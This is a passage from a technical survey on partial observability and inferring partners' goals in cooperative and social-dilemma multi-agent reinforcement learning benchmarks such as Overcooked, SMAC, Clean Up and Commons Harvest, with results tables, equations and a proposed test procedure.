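The connected arms do not have to infer each other's intentions, because the model plans for all of them together. Each arm also has a label for its job, which is close to a stated goal. When Fan and colleagues gave every arm the same label, success fell from 78% to 0% in Place Food and from 100% to 8% in Camera Alignment. In Camera Alignment, the arms still lifted the camera in 74 of 100 episodes, but lifted the meat it was supposed to film in only 8. The labels identify which arm does which job, so making them identical removes information about an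 arm's own job as well as its teammates' jobs. Because one model controls the whole team, the results do not show how well separate agents would use the same information.

### Having a partner's information and using it

Separate agents have to decide what to tell each other. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, tested this with language-model agents in 300 simulated household tasks. Each agent has some private facts, cannot enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. The researchers kept a task only if the agents completed it when they all had every private fact.

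In the actual test, the facts were private again. On the harder half of the tasks, seven leading models of the time each succeeded in only 3% to 8% of single attempts, and none solved the same task in all three attempts. Yet they correctly answered an average of 45% of the questions about what their teammates knew. These questions concern teammates' beliefs about the household, such as whether the fridge is open, and not their goals.

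Two choices in how the researchers built the task set widen the large gap between results with full disclosure and with private facts, so the gap does not measure the effect of sharing. The researchers kept only tasks that agents had solved with full disclosure. When they skipped this check, 51% of the generated tasks turned out to be unsolvable even with all the facts. They also generated new tasks from examples that models had mostly failed with private facts.

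One comparison did vary what the agents were told. The researchers normally check that the agents' private facts contain no advice on how to coordinate. When they relaxed this check, the success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. They attribute the rise to agents following the advice instead of working out what their partners knew. Relaxing the check also changed the tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

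Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and classed 37 of them as breakdowns in coordination. In seven, an agent passed on a crucial fact only after its partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its part but never made sure the teammate who needed to know found out. In four, agents wasted scarce messages, for example on a recipient they could not reach. A message channel therefore creates an inference problem for the sender. Cook B can save A a wasted trip by announcing its errand, but B first has to realise that A doesn't know about it.

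An agent that receives another agent's view may not be able to use it. *MaRiO* (Redmond, Tito Cruz and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models pictures of one scene from two or three agents' viewpoints, without saying where the agents stood. The 3,255 multiple-choice questions covered distances, hidden objects, relative positions and movement. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.7% correctly, compared with 73.2% for people and about 24% for random guessing. Accuracy was usually lower with three viewpoints than with two. A few shared landmarks helped the models match the views, but accuracy fell again in cluttered scenes, probably because there were more ways to match the wrong objects.

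When Redmond and colleagues withheld some or all of the pictures, the proprietary models did worse, but the open-source models' scores barely changed, so those models had made little use of the pictures. Newer models may well do better on both benchmarks, but the removal test remains useful for any agent. If A performs just as well without B's camera picture, either A was not using it or it added nothing to what A already had.

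### Measuring position and intention separately

These experiments score agents on finding people, killing opponents, moving objects or answering questions about knowledge and geometry, but none scores an agent's estimate of another agent's goal. A direct test could use the kitchen or a Melting Pot game, keep the egocentric window fixed and give B a new errand in each episode. Researchers would train agents with every combination of cues, because removing cues one at a time can mislead when the usefulness of one depends on the others. Agents without a cue could receive meaningless values in the same format, to keep all networks' inputs the same size.

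The test would need to measure separately how far A's estimate of B's position is from the truth and how much probability A assigns to B's true errand. The kitchens should have new layouts so that A cannot rely on remembered places. Suppose the routes to the onions and the dishes share their first four steps. A cue that gives B's world position should reduce the position error immediately, but A's estimate of the errand should stay near 50% until the routes split. If A's score improves before then, the cause must be something other than knowing the errand, such as keeping out of B's way.

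### Sharing and the difficulty of the problem

Shared information can also make good joint behaviour easier to compute. Without it, finding the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-hard, meaning that in the worst case it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. In *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, Liu and Zhang (2023) study when sharing makes such problems easier to solve.

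Agent $i$'s knowledge at step $h$ consists of common information $c_h$, which every agent has, and private information $p_{i,h}$. If the agents have no common information, the problem is a general partially observable stochastic game (POSG). If they have no private information and share a reward, they can act like a single agent with partial observations. Many systems fall between these two cases. For example, if two cooks receive each other's observations and actions one step late, everything except their latest observations is common.

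Common information helps because it gives the agents a shared starting point. If the cooks know each other's policies, both can compute the same distribution $P(s_h, p_h \mid c_h)$ over the state and everyone's private information. This removes the need for an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. One can then imagine a coordinator who knows only $c_h$ and gives each cook a rule, called a prescription, that turns its private information into probabilities for its actions:

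$$\gamma_{i,h}: \mathcal{P}_{i,h} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A}_i).$$

No actual coordinator is necessary, because each cook has $c_h$ and can work out the prescriptions for itself.

Sharing is not sufficient, however. The common information keeps growing, and planning is hard in the worst case even for a single agent with partial observations. Liu and Zhang therefore also assume observability, which requires different beliefs about the state to predict noticeably different observations. For some $\gamma > 0$ (not the discount factor) and any two distributions $b$ and $b'$ over states,

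$$\lVert \mathbb{O}_h^\top b - \mathbb{O}_h^\top b' \rVert_1 \ge \gamma\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1,$$

where $\mathbb{O}_h^\top b$ is the distribution of the agents' joint observations when the state follows $b$. Under this condition, recent observations contain most of what matters, so the agents can replace the long common history with a short recent part of it.

Liu and Zhang's algorithm learns an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time and with quasi-polynomially many samples, if the observability condition holds and agents share information in one of several standard ways. Quasi-polynomial growth, such as $n^{\log n}$, is faster than any polynomial but much slower than exponential. Liu and Zhang also prove hardness results to justify requiring both observability and sharing.

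An equilibrium may still be a poor result for a team. If two agents earn 10 points for meeting at one door and 5 for meeting at another, always meeting at the second door is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. Finding the best joint policy within similar limits requires further assumptions about the problem's structure.

The policies in these results take the common information as an input, so the agents must share it while they act, not only in training. Small windows also tend to violate the observability condition. If two states of the kitchen differ only in a cell outside both cooks' windows, they produce identical observations, so the left-hand side of the inequality is zero and no positive $\gamma$ satisfies it. A ceiling camera that shows the cell to both cooks would solve this, but exchanging current observations would not, because neither cook can see that cell.

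## Which benchmarks require agents to infer what is hidden

A cue can improve inference only if the environment requires agents to infer something, and a small observation window does not guarantee that it does. If the kitchen, the recipe and the cooks' starting cells never change, two cooks could deliver soups by repeating a memorised list of moves, even with blank windows.

Even in a kitchen that varies, Cook A may not need to infer what is outside its window. The hidden cells may contain nothing that affects A's choice, such as a shelf nobody uses. A may get the same information from inside its window, for example by counting the onions in the pot to tell how many trips the cooks have made. Or the cooks may follow a fixed convention, such as B always fetching the onions, so A doesn't need the information.

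*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) therefore calls partial observability meaningful only when one agent observes something that matters for another agent's present or future actions, and the other agent neither knows it nor can infer it from its own observation. In the kitchen, the recipe meets this definition while B stands next to the indicator and A does not, provided nothing in A's view reveals the recipe.

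### StarCraft battles that agents can win blind

If an environment always starts in the same state and its rules are deterministic, there is an optimal joint policy that is open-loop, meaning it needs only the time step and each agent's identity. Ellis and colleagues used this fact to test the StarCraft benchmark SMAC. They trained agents with two common algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, and let them observe only their own identity and the time step. The algorithms still used the full state during training.

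On several maps, the blind MAPPO agents won as often as agents with normal observations. In the battles of 8 units against 9 and 27 against 30, they did clearly worse than sighted agents but still had high win rates. The blind agents failed to learn a good policy with either algorithm on only four maps, including the one with 5 units against 6.

A second test used QMIX's estimates of the team's future reward. A network that received only the time step could reproduce these estimates with an error of 5% to 10% of their average for most of an episode, and about 15% at the peak. The units' observations therefore had little influence on the estimates.

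Yu and colleagues compared critics in three StarCraft battles, but agents can often win two of them without observing anything, so differences between critics in those two are poor evidence about inferring hidden information. Where blind agents fail, agents do need to observe something, but it may be an enemy in plain view, so the failure doesn't prove that they must infer what is hidden.

SMACv2 draws each team's units and starting positions at random in every episode, and it changes the units' sight and attack ranges. Blind policies no longer succeed, and the leading algorithms of the time struggled with many of the new battles. Random starts force agents to use what they see, but they don't make one agent's observations matter to another, particularly when wide fields of view let teammates see mostly the same things. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder variant in which only the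 first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it while it is in range. Its teammates may not see that enemy and then have to infer its presence from the first agent's behaviour.

### Overcooked before and after its redesign

Cooks can see everything in the original Overcooked, yet those from separate training runs often fail when paired. Gessler and colleagues tested whether this happens because small differences in route or timing put a cook in situations it never met in training. That explanation is simpler than the apparent one, that the cooks fail to understand each other's intentions.

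Ten cooks each trained with copies of themselves. In a second version, the ten cooks were repeatedly paired with one another, and every tenth state from those episodes was used as a starting point for further training. Each cook still trained only with copies of itself, so the cooks could not develop shared conventions. The table gives the cooks' average scores when paired with a copy and with a cook from another run.

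| Kitchen | Ordinary training: copy / other cook | Added starting states: copy / other cook |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

Two of the kitchens had hardly any gap to explain. In Forced Coordination, the extra states removed nearly all of the gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states cause most of the failures. That is fair for Forced Coordination but a little too strong for Coordination Ring, where 60% of the gap remained. Even there, scores with other cooks doubled without any training in making inferences about a partner.

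They also built a small game to isolate the effect. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights one of two bulbs depending on the animal. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Every button gives Bob the answer, so the players have nothing to agree on. Yet agents from separate training runs failed when paired, because each Bob had learned the meaning of only the few bulbs its own Alice used. A Bob that had trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with every partner.

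OvercookedV2 changes the game so that familiarity with more states is not enough. Besides the small views and the recipe indicator described earlier, it draws the recipe at random, so one cook may know it when the other does not, and it gives the cooks ways to communicate. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) distinguishes arbitrary signals, whose meaning the cooks must agree on, from a button that reveals the recipe without prior agreement. Cooks that train together may settle on a private code, such as leaving a dish on a particular counter, which a new partner cannot read.

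The benchmark has six new kitchens, in three pairs. One pair rewards communication that a stranger can understand. Another requires the cooks to establish a code during the episode, because no fixed policy works with every partner. In the third, a cook who knows the recipe has to demonstrate it by cooking. Exposure to a wide range of states did not solve these tasks. Other-play, a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions, improved some results. Still, every method performed poorly in many of the kitchens, especially where cooks had to adapt during the episode.

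The recipe is a fact about the environment, so even here an agent can score well without a general understanding of its partner's intentions. But when A cannot see the indicator, it has to interpret what B is doing, which is much closer to inferring a goal than what the original game required.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

Trained agents do not necessarily behave as a benchmark's designer intended. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined agents in 37 scenarios. These included scenarios from the Multi-Particle Environments, Hanabi, both versions of Overcooked, SMAX (a faster imitation of SMAC and SMACv2) and MaBrax (in which each agent controls some of a simulated robot's joints).

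The researchers trained IPPO and MAPPO agents, with and without recurrent memory, ten times each. In the original Overcooked they used only IPPO, since MAPPO's full-state critic has no advantage when every agent already sees the full state. They first tested whether agents benefited from memory. They counted memory as beneficial only if recurrent agents scored significantly higher than memoryless ones (p < 0.05) and the recurrent agents' actions depended on their history.

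The measure of that dependence is history-action relevance (HAR). For agent $i$,

$$\text{HAR} = I(h_i^{t-1};\, a_i^t \mid o_i^t), \qquad \text{HAR}^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\text{HAR}}{\mathbb{H}(a_i^t \mid o_i^t)}.$$

Here $h_i^{t-1}$ is the history before the current observation $o_i^t$, and $\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, the average uncertainty about the action. Some uncertainty may remain once the current observation is known, and the normalised version gives the fraction of it that the history removes. For example, if A's observation is the same on two occasions, but A goes left only when it saw B go right earlier, HAR is positive.

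The second question was whether a teammate's private information helps predict an agent's actions. Private information flow (PIF) measures this as

$$\text{PIF}_{i \to j} = I(h_i^t;\, a_j^t \mid h_j^t), \qquad \text{PIF}^{\text{norm}}_{i \to j} = \frac{\text{PIF}_{i \to j}}{\mathbb{H}(a_j^t \mid h_j^t)}.$$

It is the information that $i$'s history adds about $j$'s action once $j$'s own history, including its current observation, is known. Tessera and colleagues counted an estimate if it exceeded the average they got by repeating the calculation with the order of each agent's actions shuffled within every episode.

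| Environment | Memory helped | Teammate's information helped predict actions |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Particle Environments | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Total | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 |

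Two other measures concern coordination. In 24 scenarios, two agents' simultaneous actions were related beyond what their current observations explain. In 30 scenarios, one agent's past helped predict another's next action, given the second agent's own past but not its current observation. This second relationship can arise without either agent inferring the other's intentions. For example, if A puts the third onion in the pot, and B sees the full pot and fetches a dish, A's past helps predict B's action.

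The Multi-Particle Environments were the only suite where every scenario met all four criteria. One scenario is the landmark-covering task that Matiisen and colleagues used, where agents see everyone's positions but not the others' velocities. Memory may help because a recurrent agent can compare successive positions to work out where a teammate is heading. An environment can therefore require this kind of inference without limiting agents to a small field of view.

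Memory helped on every SMAX map, which seems to conflict with the finding that blind agents win many StarCraft battles. The difference may arise because SMAX is a different simulator. Memory may also have helped because a recurrent network can count steps and so follow a memorised sequence of actions, which a memoryless network without a clock cannot do. A benefit from memory therefore does not prove that an agent remembers anything about the others.

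### Why memory did not help in OvercookedV2

In OvercookedV2, a teammate's information was relevant in nine of the 11 kitchens, but remembering the past helped in none. Both results can hold partly because a cook may find clues to the hidden recipe in its current view. If B reads the indicator and returns with the right ingredient, A can see what B is carrying and fetch more of the same. What B saw has then influenced A's action without A remembering anything. Tessera and colleagues also counted private information flow as present if any of the four kinds of agent showed it, including the memoryless ones.

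Training difficulty may also explain why memory helped in none of the 11 kitchens. Recurrent agents typically scored lower than memoryless agents in nine of them, by 60.6 points in one kitchen. A recurrent network can ignore its memory, so with ideal training it should never do worse. These lower scores therefore indicate that the recurrent agents were harder to train with the available experience and settings. Agents trained with a better method might still benefit from memory. The same caution applies to Hanabi, a game famous for requiring players to reason about what others know, where the audit found no significant benefit from memory.

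The audit also evaluated agents with their training partners. OvercookedV2 was designed for unfamiliar partners, and agents that have trained together can rely on a convention for much of what they would otherwise have to infer. So the audit does not contradict Gessler and colleagues' finding that agents struggle with unfamiliar partners in OvercookedV2.

### Limits of the audit's measures

Tessera and colleagues note that their measures describe the trained policies, not the best or worst that an environment allows, and that their estimates are biased when data are limited. Memoryless agents show the size of this bias for history-action relevance (HAR). They choose each action from the current observation alone, so their true HAR is zero, but in one OvercookedV2 kitchen the normalised estimate was 0.26 for memoryless IPPO agents and 0.24 for recurrent ones. The estimate exceeded the shuffled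 baseline in all 37 scenarios, so that part of the test excluded none of them.

Private information flow has a deeper problem. All of these agents choose their actions from their own histories, with a policy $\pi_j(a_j \mid h_j)$. Once $h_j^t$ is known, only the random draw of the action remains uncertain, and a teammate's history cannot help predict that. Taken literally, the formula gives

$$I(h_i^t;\, a_j^t \mid h_j^t) = 0$$

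for every agent in the audit. The positive values must therefore come from estimation. The method compares moments at which $j$'s history was similar, since identical histories rarely recur. This leaves some of $j$'s own information unaccounted for, and $i$'s history can stand in for it because both agents have been in the same kitchen. Shuffling the actions does not correct for this, since it also breaks the link between $j$'s actions and $j$'s own observations.

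The rise in passing kitchens, from one in five in Overcooked to nine in 11 in OvercookedV2, may still reflect the redesign, because a random recipe that affects both cooks makes their histories and actions more closely related. Tessera and colleagues take this as confirmation that the measure detects what the designers intended. But OvercookedV2 kitchens also had more chances to pass, with four kinds of agent per kitchen rather than two, and exceeding the average of a shuffled baseline is a weaker test than statistical significance.

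Even a perfect estimate would show only statistical dependence. If both cooks have read the recipe, each one's history helps an outside observer predict what the other will do, though neither pays attention to its partner. As with probes, testing whether A uses the information requires changing it. Tessera and colleagues ran a similar test on observations in general by adding random noise to them. Performance fell more in the landmark task, where actions had depended more closely on observations, than in a task where agents could also send each other messages.

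### Changing how much agents see

Training the same agents with a larger window is a more direct way to find out how much a small one lowers performance. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) did this with cooks that had to learn 20 randomly generated kitchens one after another. The cooks saw either the whole kitchen or a window that moved and turned with them. Their score was the average number of soups they delivered across all 20 kitchens after the last one, relative to what an ideal cook could deliver alone.

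With the standard network, the small window lowered the score under all three learning algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues then replaced the encoder, the part of the network that processes the observation, with a convolutional network. The standard encoder treats every cell as a separate input, so it has to learn to recognise a pot separately in each position. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. This change recovered most of the lost score, and in medium-sized kitchens the cooks with small windows often outscored full-view cooks using the standard encoder.

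An encoder cannot restore hidden cells, so whatever part of the loss it recovered came from the standard network's difficulty in using the information it had. A researcher who had tested only the standard encoder could easily have blamed the whole loss on the observation window.

The window may still have lowered scores, because the comparison lacks a full-view cook with the convolutional encoder in the medium-sized kitchens, and such a cook might have scored higher still. In a separate full-view test in the smallest kitchens, the convolutional encoder lowered the scores of two learning methods and made little difference to a third, but those kitchens were only six or seven cells across, compared with eight or nine for the medium-sized ones. The small window also changed the coordinates in addition to hiding cells. Because the cooks learned the kitchens in sequence, a low final score may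 partly reflect forgetting.

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied the sight radius in three SMAC battles. They tested both QMIX and programs that Codex, an AI coding agent, had written after reading the simulator's source code. Each unit ran its program on its own observations. Codex wrote the programs for the usual radius of 9, and the researchers ran them unchanged at 5 and 15. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

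| Battle | Player | Radius 5 | Radius 9 | Radius 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units against 5 | QMIX | 83.7% | 69.8% | 66.0% |
| | Program | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 against 9, one unit type | QMIX | 95.3% | 94.8% | 96.7% |
| | Program | 4.0% | 85.3% | 97.7% |
| 8 against 9, two unit types | QMIX | 31.0% | 6.3% | 21.7% |
| | Program | 5.7% | 100% | 100% |

A wider view did not reliably help QMIX. In the second battle, QMIX won 95.3% of the time with the shorter sight radius, so the units could still see enough to win. The program's win rate fell from 85.3% to 4.0% at that radius because its rules relied on seeing nearby units that were now out of range. When Codex revised the program for the shorter radius without testing it, the win rate fell further, to 1.7%.

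The third battle also shows how much results can depend on chance in training. QMIX's average of 31.0% at radius 5 has a standard deviation of 53.7 points, which is possible only if one run won 93% of its battles and the other two won none. Even in this battle, one team learned to win nearly every time with short sight. With three runs per radius, the differences between QMIX's averages in this battle cannot be interpreted.

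### A large gap as a condition

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes such comparisons a requirement for benchmarks. In its suite, POBAX, agents that receive more information about the state must perform much better than agents that receive less, with everything else roughly equal. If the performance gap is large, an agent can improve by remembering useful facts. If it is small, either the hidden information is unimportant or some other difficulty prevents agents from using it.

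Tao and colleagues illustrate the problem with simulated walking robots. In several tasks, recurrent agents that received only part of the state, such as positions without velocities, outperformed memoryless agents that received all of it. The recurrent agents had no extra information, so their advantage must have come from the network or the way it learned. Wider networks improved results in one walking task, and in a maze the scores depended on how many copies of the environment ran in parallel during training. They recommend fixing such settings for each environment before comparing algorithms.

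Their example of a well-designed comparison is the game Battleship, where a player fires at hidden ships on a grid. One agent learns only whether its last shot hit. A second receives a record of all its earlier shots and their results, and a third also sees the ships. An agent with a good memory should match the second agent. It usually can't match the third, because memory can't reveal where the ships are.

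The same distinction matters in the kitchen. Cook A could receive its current window, a map of everything it has seen so far, or a view of the whole room. Better memory can close the performance gap between the first two. To close the remaining gap between the map and the whole room, A has to guess better, go and look, or receive a cue. The full view also helps A find onions and avoid collisions, so even a large gap between the window and the whole room is not evidence that B's intention matters. Testing that requires adding a cook that has the same view as A but also knows what B intends to do.

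### A procedure for testing a cue

The following procedure tests whether B's world position helps A infer B's errand. It builds on the earlier comparison of cue combinations and adds controls for the problems found in these benchmarks.

1. **Check that the errand matters.** Train one version of A that also receives B's true errand, and a blind version that receives only the time step and its own identity. If knowing the errand does not raise the score, this kitchen cannot show whether inferring it is useful. If the blind version scores nearly as well as the ordinary one, the kitchen needs more variation in its layouts, recipes or starting positions.
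2. **Match the networks.** Use the same encoder, width, training time and effort in tuning for agents with and without the cue. The meaningless values for agents without it can be position readings from unrelated episodes, so that they look realistic. Then repeat the comparison with a different encoder, since MEAL's results changed substantially when the encoder did.
3. **Vary memory separately.** Train agents with and without memory, each with and without the cue, and give all of them the time step so that memory does not help merely by counting. Include an agent that receives a map of everything it has seen. If the cue helps only memoryless agents, it is probably replacing something that A could have remembered.
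4. **Use unfamiliar partners.** Some should come from separate training runs, as in PIP's local-view Overcooked test, and others should be scripted, with an errand that the researcher sets at random. Training should also start from a wide range of states. Otherwise A may fail with a stranger simply because it has never been in that situation.
5. **Measure goal prediction separately from the score.** Record A's histories with and without the cue, and train equally powerful classifiers to predict B's errand from each set. Test them on new partners before B reaches its destination, and score the probability they give to the true errand. This measures how much usable information the cue adds, whether or not A's policy uses it.
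6. **Change the cue.** Exchange the position readings between two matched episodes, as in the memory and message swaps described earlier, and check whether A's next errand changes as expected.

To compare cues across kitchens with different scoring, one can express each gain as a share of what knowing the errand would be worth:

$$\frac{J_{\text{cue}} - J_{\text{local}}}{J_{\text{errand}} - J_{\text{local}}},$$

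where $J$ is the average score with the cue, with the local view alone, or with the local view and B's true errand. A value of 0.5 means that the cue raised the score by half as much as knowing the errand did. It doesn't mean that A inferred the errand half the time, because a position cue can also raise the score in other ways. It can even push the ratio above 1, for example by helping A avoid collisions. The ratio therefore has to be read alongside the prediction results.

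| Prediction of B's errand | A's score | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improves | The cue helps A infer the errand, if exchanging the readings also changes A's choices as expected |
| Improves | Unchanged | The information is available, but A has not learned to use it |
| Unchanged | Improves | The cue helps in another way, such as finding B or keeping out of its path |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The cue adds nothing useful, or the networks cannot extract it |

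## Local views in social dilemmas

The two cooks share one reward, so A only needs to know which part of the work B has taken on. When agents have separate rewards, A may also need to know whether B is doing its share. (The Melting Pot task in which PIP did well was cooperative, so it did not test this.)

### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

In the game Clean Up, agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing when waste fills a river, and cleaning the river restores growth but earns the cleaner no points. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) points out that the cleaning beam works only at short range, so agents have to leave the orchard to clean. In Commons Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, and not at all when none do. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch therefore destroys the patch for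 everyone.

Both games are sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperating or defecting is a whole course of behaviour instead of a single move. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, give the formal conditions. In slightly simplified notation, let $C(k)$ be the average return of a cooperating agent when $k$ of the other $N-1$ agents cooperate, and $D(k)$ the average return of a defecting agent. A game is a sequential social dilemma if

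$$C(N-1) > D(0), \qquad C(N-1) > C(0),$$

and if $D(k) > C(k)$ for small $k$, for large $k$ or for both. The first inequality means that agents do better when all cooperate than when all defect, and the second that a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors. If defecting pays when few others cooperate, agents have a motive called fear. If it pays when many others cooperate, the motive is greed.

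A small observation window can hide evidence of cooperation in both games. An agent in the orchard may not see the river, so if apples keep growing, it can infer that somebody is cleaning the river but not who. In Commons Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked. If agent B walks away from the last apple in a patch, it may be sparing the patch or may not have noticed the apple.

Guo and colleagues tested eight language models on versions of these games with hidden rules. Each agent saw an 11-by-11 area around itself, kept notes and could not send messages. In teams of five copies of one model, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning, and every team eventually used up the apples in the harvesting game. Even the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not solve the dilemma, though it described it in its notes. The researchers did not vary the size of the visible area, so these failures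 may have little to do with the cells outside it.

### Judging others by results

An agent that cannot see its partner's actions can still use its own rewards to judge the partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, tested this in Fishery, a game where two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and cannot see across it. Young fish are worth 1 point, but those that swim to the other side mature on the way and are worth 3, so cooperating means leaving young fish for the partner.

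Suppose one young fish appears on each side every ten steps, and the agents catch every fish they try to catch. Two cooperators each earn 0.3 points per step. If B defects and catches its young fish as well, B earns 0.4 and A earns nothing. Peysakhovich and Lerer's agent cooperates as long as its average reward exceeds a threshold,

$$T = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD},$$

where $\rho_{CC}$ is its reward rate when both cooperate, $\rho_{CD}$ is its rate when only it cooperates, and $\alpha$ sets how lenient it is. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold here is 0.285. Since real catches vary, the version they tested bases the threshold on the lowest tenth of simulated cooperative games. Their agents kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

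The rule works less well when rewards are a noisy signal of behaviour. In a version of the video game Pong, each time a player scored, the other lost 2 points on average, but the losses were rare and large. A defector could score many times before its partner noticed any harm, and in short games it exploited agents that judged their partner by their own rewards. It could not exploit agents that judged each action by its expected effect, but those agents had to see the action. Rewards are also less informative in larger groups. If apples become scarce in a five-player game of Clean Up, A can tell that the group is cleaning too little, but not which players are responsible.

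Agents can fill this gap by telling each other what they have seen. In *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026), each agent forms opinions of the others from the helpful or harmful behaviour it sees within its own window. It then averages its opinions with those of agents within a set radius, which can range from zero to the whole map. In Commons Harvest, sharing opinions raised rewards and made behaviour more peaceful and sustainable. Better inference explains only part of this, because an agent's reputation also changed its reward. Averaging can also spread mistaken opinions.

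### Self-referenced social preferences

Researchers can also add a social preference to an agent's objective, so that it depends partly on other agents' outcomes. This usually requires access to the others' rewards, which a simulator can supply but an agent could not normally observe. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) replaces those rewards with estimates. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then estimates what it would have received in another agent's place.

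Let $\tau_i^t$ be agent $i$'s transition at step $t$, which consists of an observation, an action and the next observation. The agent fits a model $f_i$ to its own transitions by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i(\tau_i^t) - r_i^t)^2\big].$$

It then applies the same model to agent $j$'s transitions and keeps a running total in which older rewards count for less:

$$\hat r_{ij}^t = f_i(\tau_j^t), \qquad e_{ij}^t = c\, e_{ij}^{t-1} + \hat r_{ij}^t,$$

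where $c$ is below 1. This works because every observation is centred on the agent that receives it, so eating an apple looks the same to $i$'s model whichever agent eats it.

The running total covers only past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even if apples are about to grow for it. An optional look-ahead corrects for this by adding the value that $i$'s own critic assigns to $j$'s next observation:

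$$x_{ij}^t = e_{ij}^t + w\,\gamma\, V_i(o_j^{t+1}),$$

where $w$ puts the two terms on the same scale. An inequity-averse agent, which dislikes both being behind and being ahead, then learns from

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}[x_{ij}^t - x_{ii}^t]_+ - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}[x_{ii}^t - x_{ij}^t]_+,$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise. A benevolent agent simply values the others' gains. Mohamed and colleagues found that benevolence generally worked best when they left the reward unchanged and altered the policy update instead. The agent computes an advantage for each of the others' transitions, using its own reward model and critic, and adds a weighted average of these to its own advantage.

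During training, the method gives each agent the observations and actions of all the others, including agents far outside its own window, so it does not infer anything from a purely local view. Only the others' rewards remain hidden. The others' observations are therefore privileged information, as in LIAM. The method also estimates how well $j$ is doing rather than what $j$ intends.

In the main experiments, every agent saw the whole map. The table shows average returns over eight training runs, with five agents in Clean Up and seven in Commons Harvest. The self-referenced benevolent agents used the altered policy update, and the self-referenced inequity-averse agents used the look-ahead.

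| Agents | Clean Up: group | Clean Up: poorest agent | Commons Harvest: group | Commons Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No social preference | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolent, self-referenced | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, self-referenced | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

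In Clean Up, the self-referenced agents produced far more than agents without a social preference. The inequity-averse ones also shared the cleaning. Their two poorest members did 51% of it, compared with 40% under an equal split. Benevolent agents with true rewards divided into eaters and cleaners, and the poorest agent earned nothing.

True rewards gave higher production in Commons Harvest, but one agent took most of the apples. The large negative scores come from a beam that takes 1 point from the agent firing it and 50 from the agent it hits. Inequity-averse agents have a reason to fire at anyone who is ahead of them. Equal returns are weak evidence of cooperation in this game, because the poorest agent in a control group whose members ignored each other's outcomes still scored 31 points, more than the poorest agent in any group in the table.

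### The same agents with a small window

Mohamed and colleagues then limited each agent's view to the 15-by-15 area around it, which is at most half of the Clean Up map. The full view was also centred on the agent, so this change hid cells without changing the coordinates. The table gives group returns in Clean Up, which are not directly comparable with those above because the researchers retuned every method and trained for 7 million steps instead of 5 million.

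| Agents | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, true rewards | about 1,900 | 2,196 |
| Benevolent, self-referenced | about 1,280 | 1,725 |
| Inequity-averse, self-referenced | 0 | about 400 |

The self-referenced benevolent agents still cooperated, and with memory they divided the returns better than any other group. With true rewards, the poorest agent again earned nothing. In Commons Harvest, self-referenced benevolent agents earned 646 points without memory and 482 with it, compared with 187 for agents without a social preference.

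The self-referenced inequity-averse agents shared the work well with a full view but stopped cooperating with local views. Their reward estimates still had a correlation of between 0.98 and 0.99 with the true rewards, so the estimates were not the cause. This accuracy is unsurprising, because an agent eats an apple inside its own window, and the other agents received that window during training.

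The look-ahead caused the collapse. Without it, the same agents earned 111 points instead of none. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards earned 573 points without a look-ahead and none with one. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to $i$'s critic having to value a small view of a part of the map that $i$ may know poorly. If B is at the river, its window may not include the apples that will soon grow, so A misjudges how well off B is and reacts to an inequality that does not exist.

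So even with B's own observations, A could recognise B's present reward much better than B's prospects. An agent limited to its own window would find this harder, because it would first have to reconstruct what B sees. Mohamed and colleagues did not test this case.

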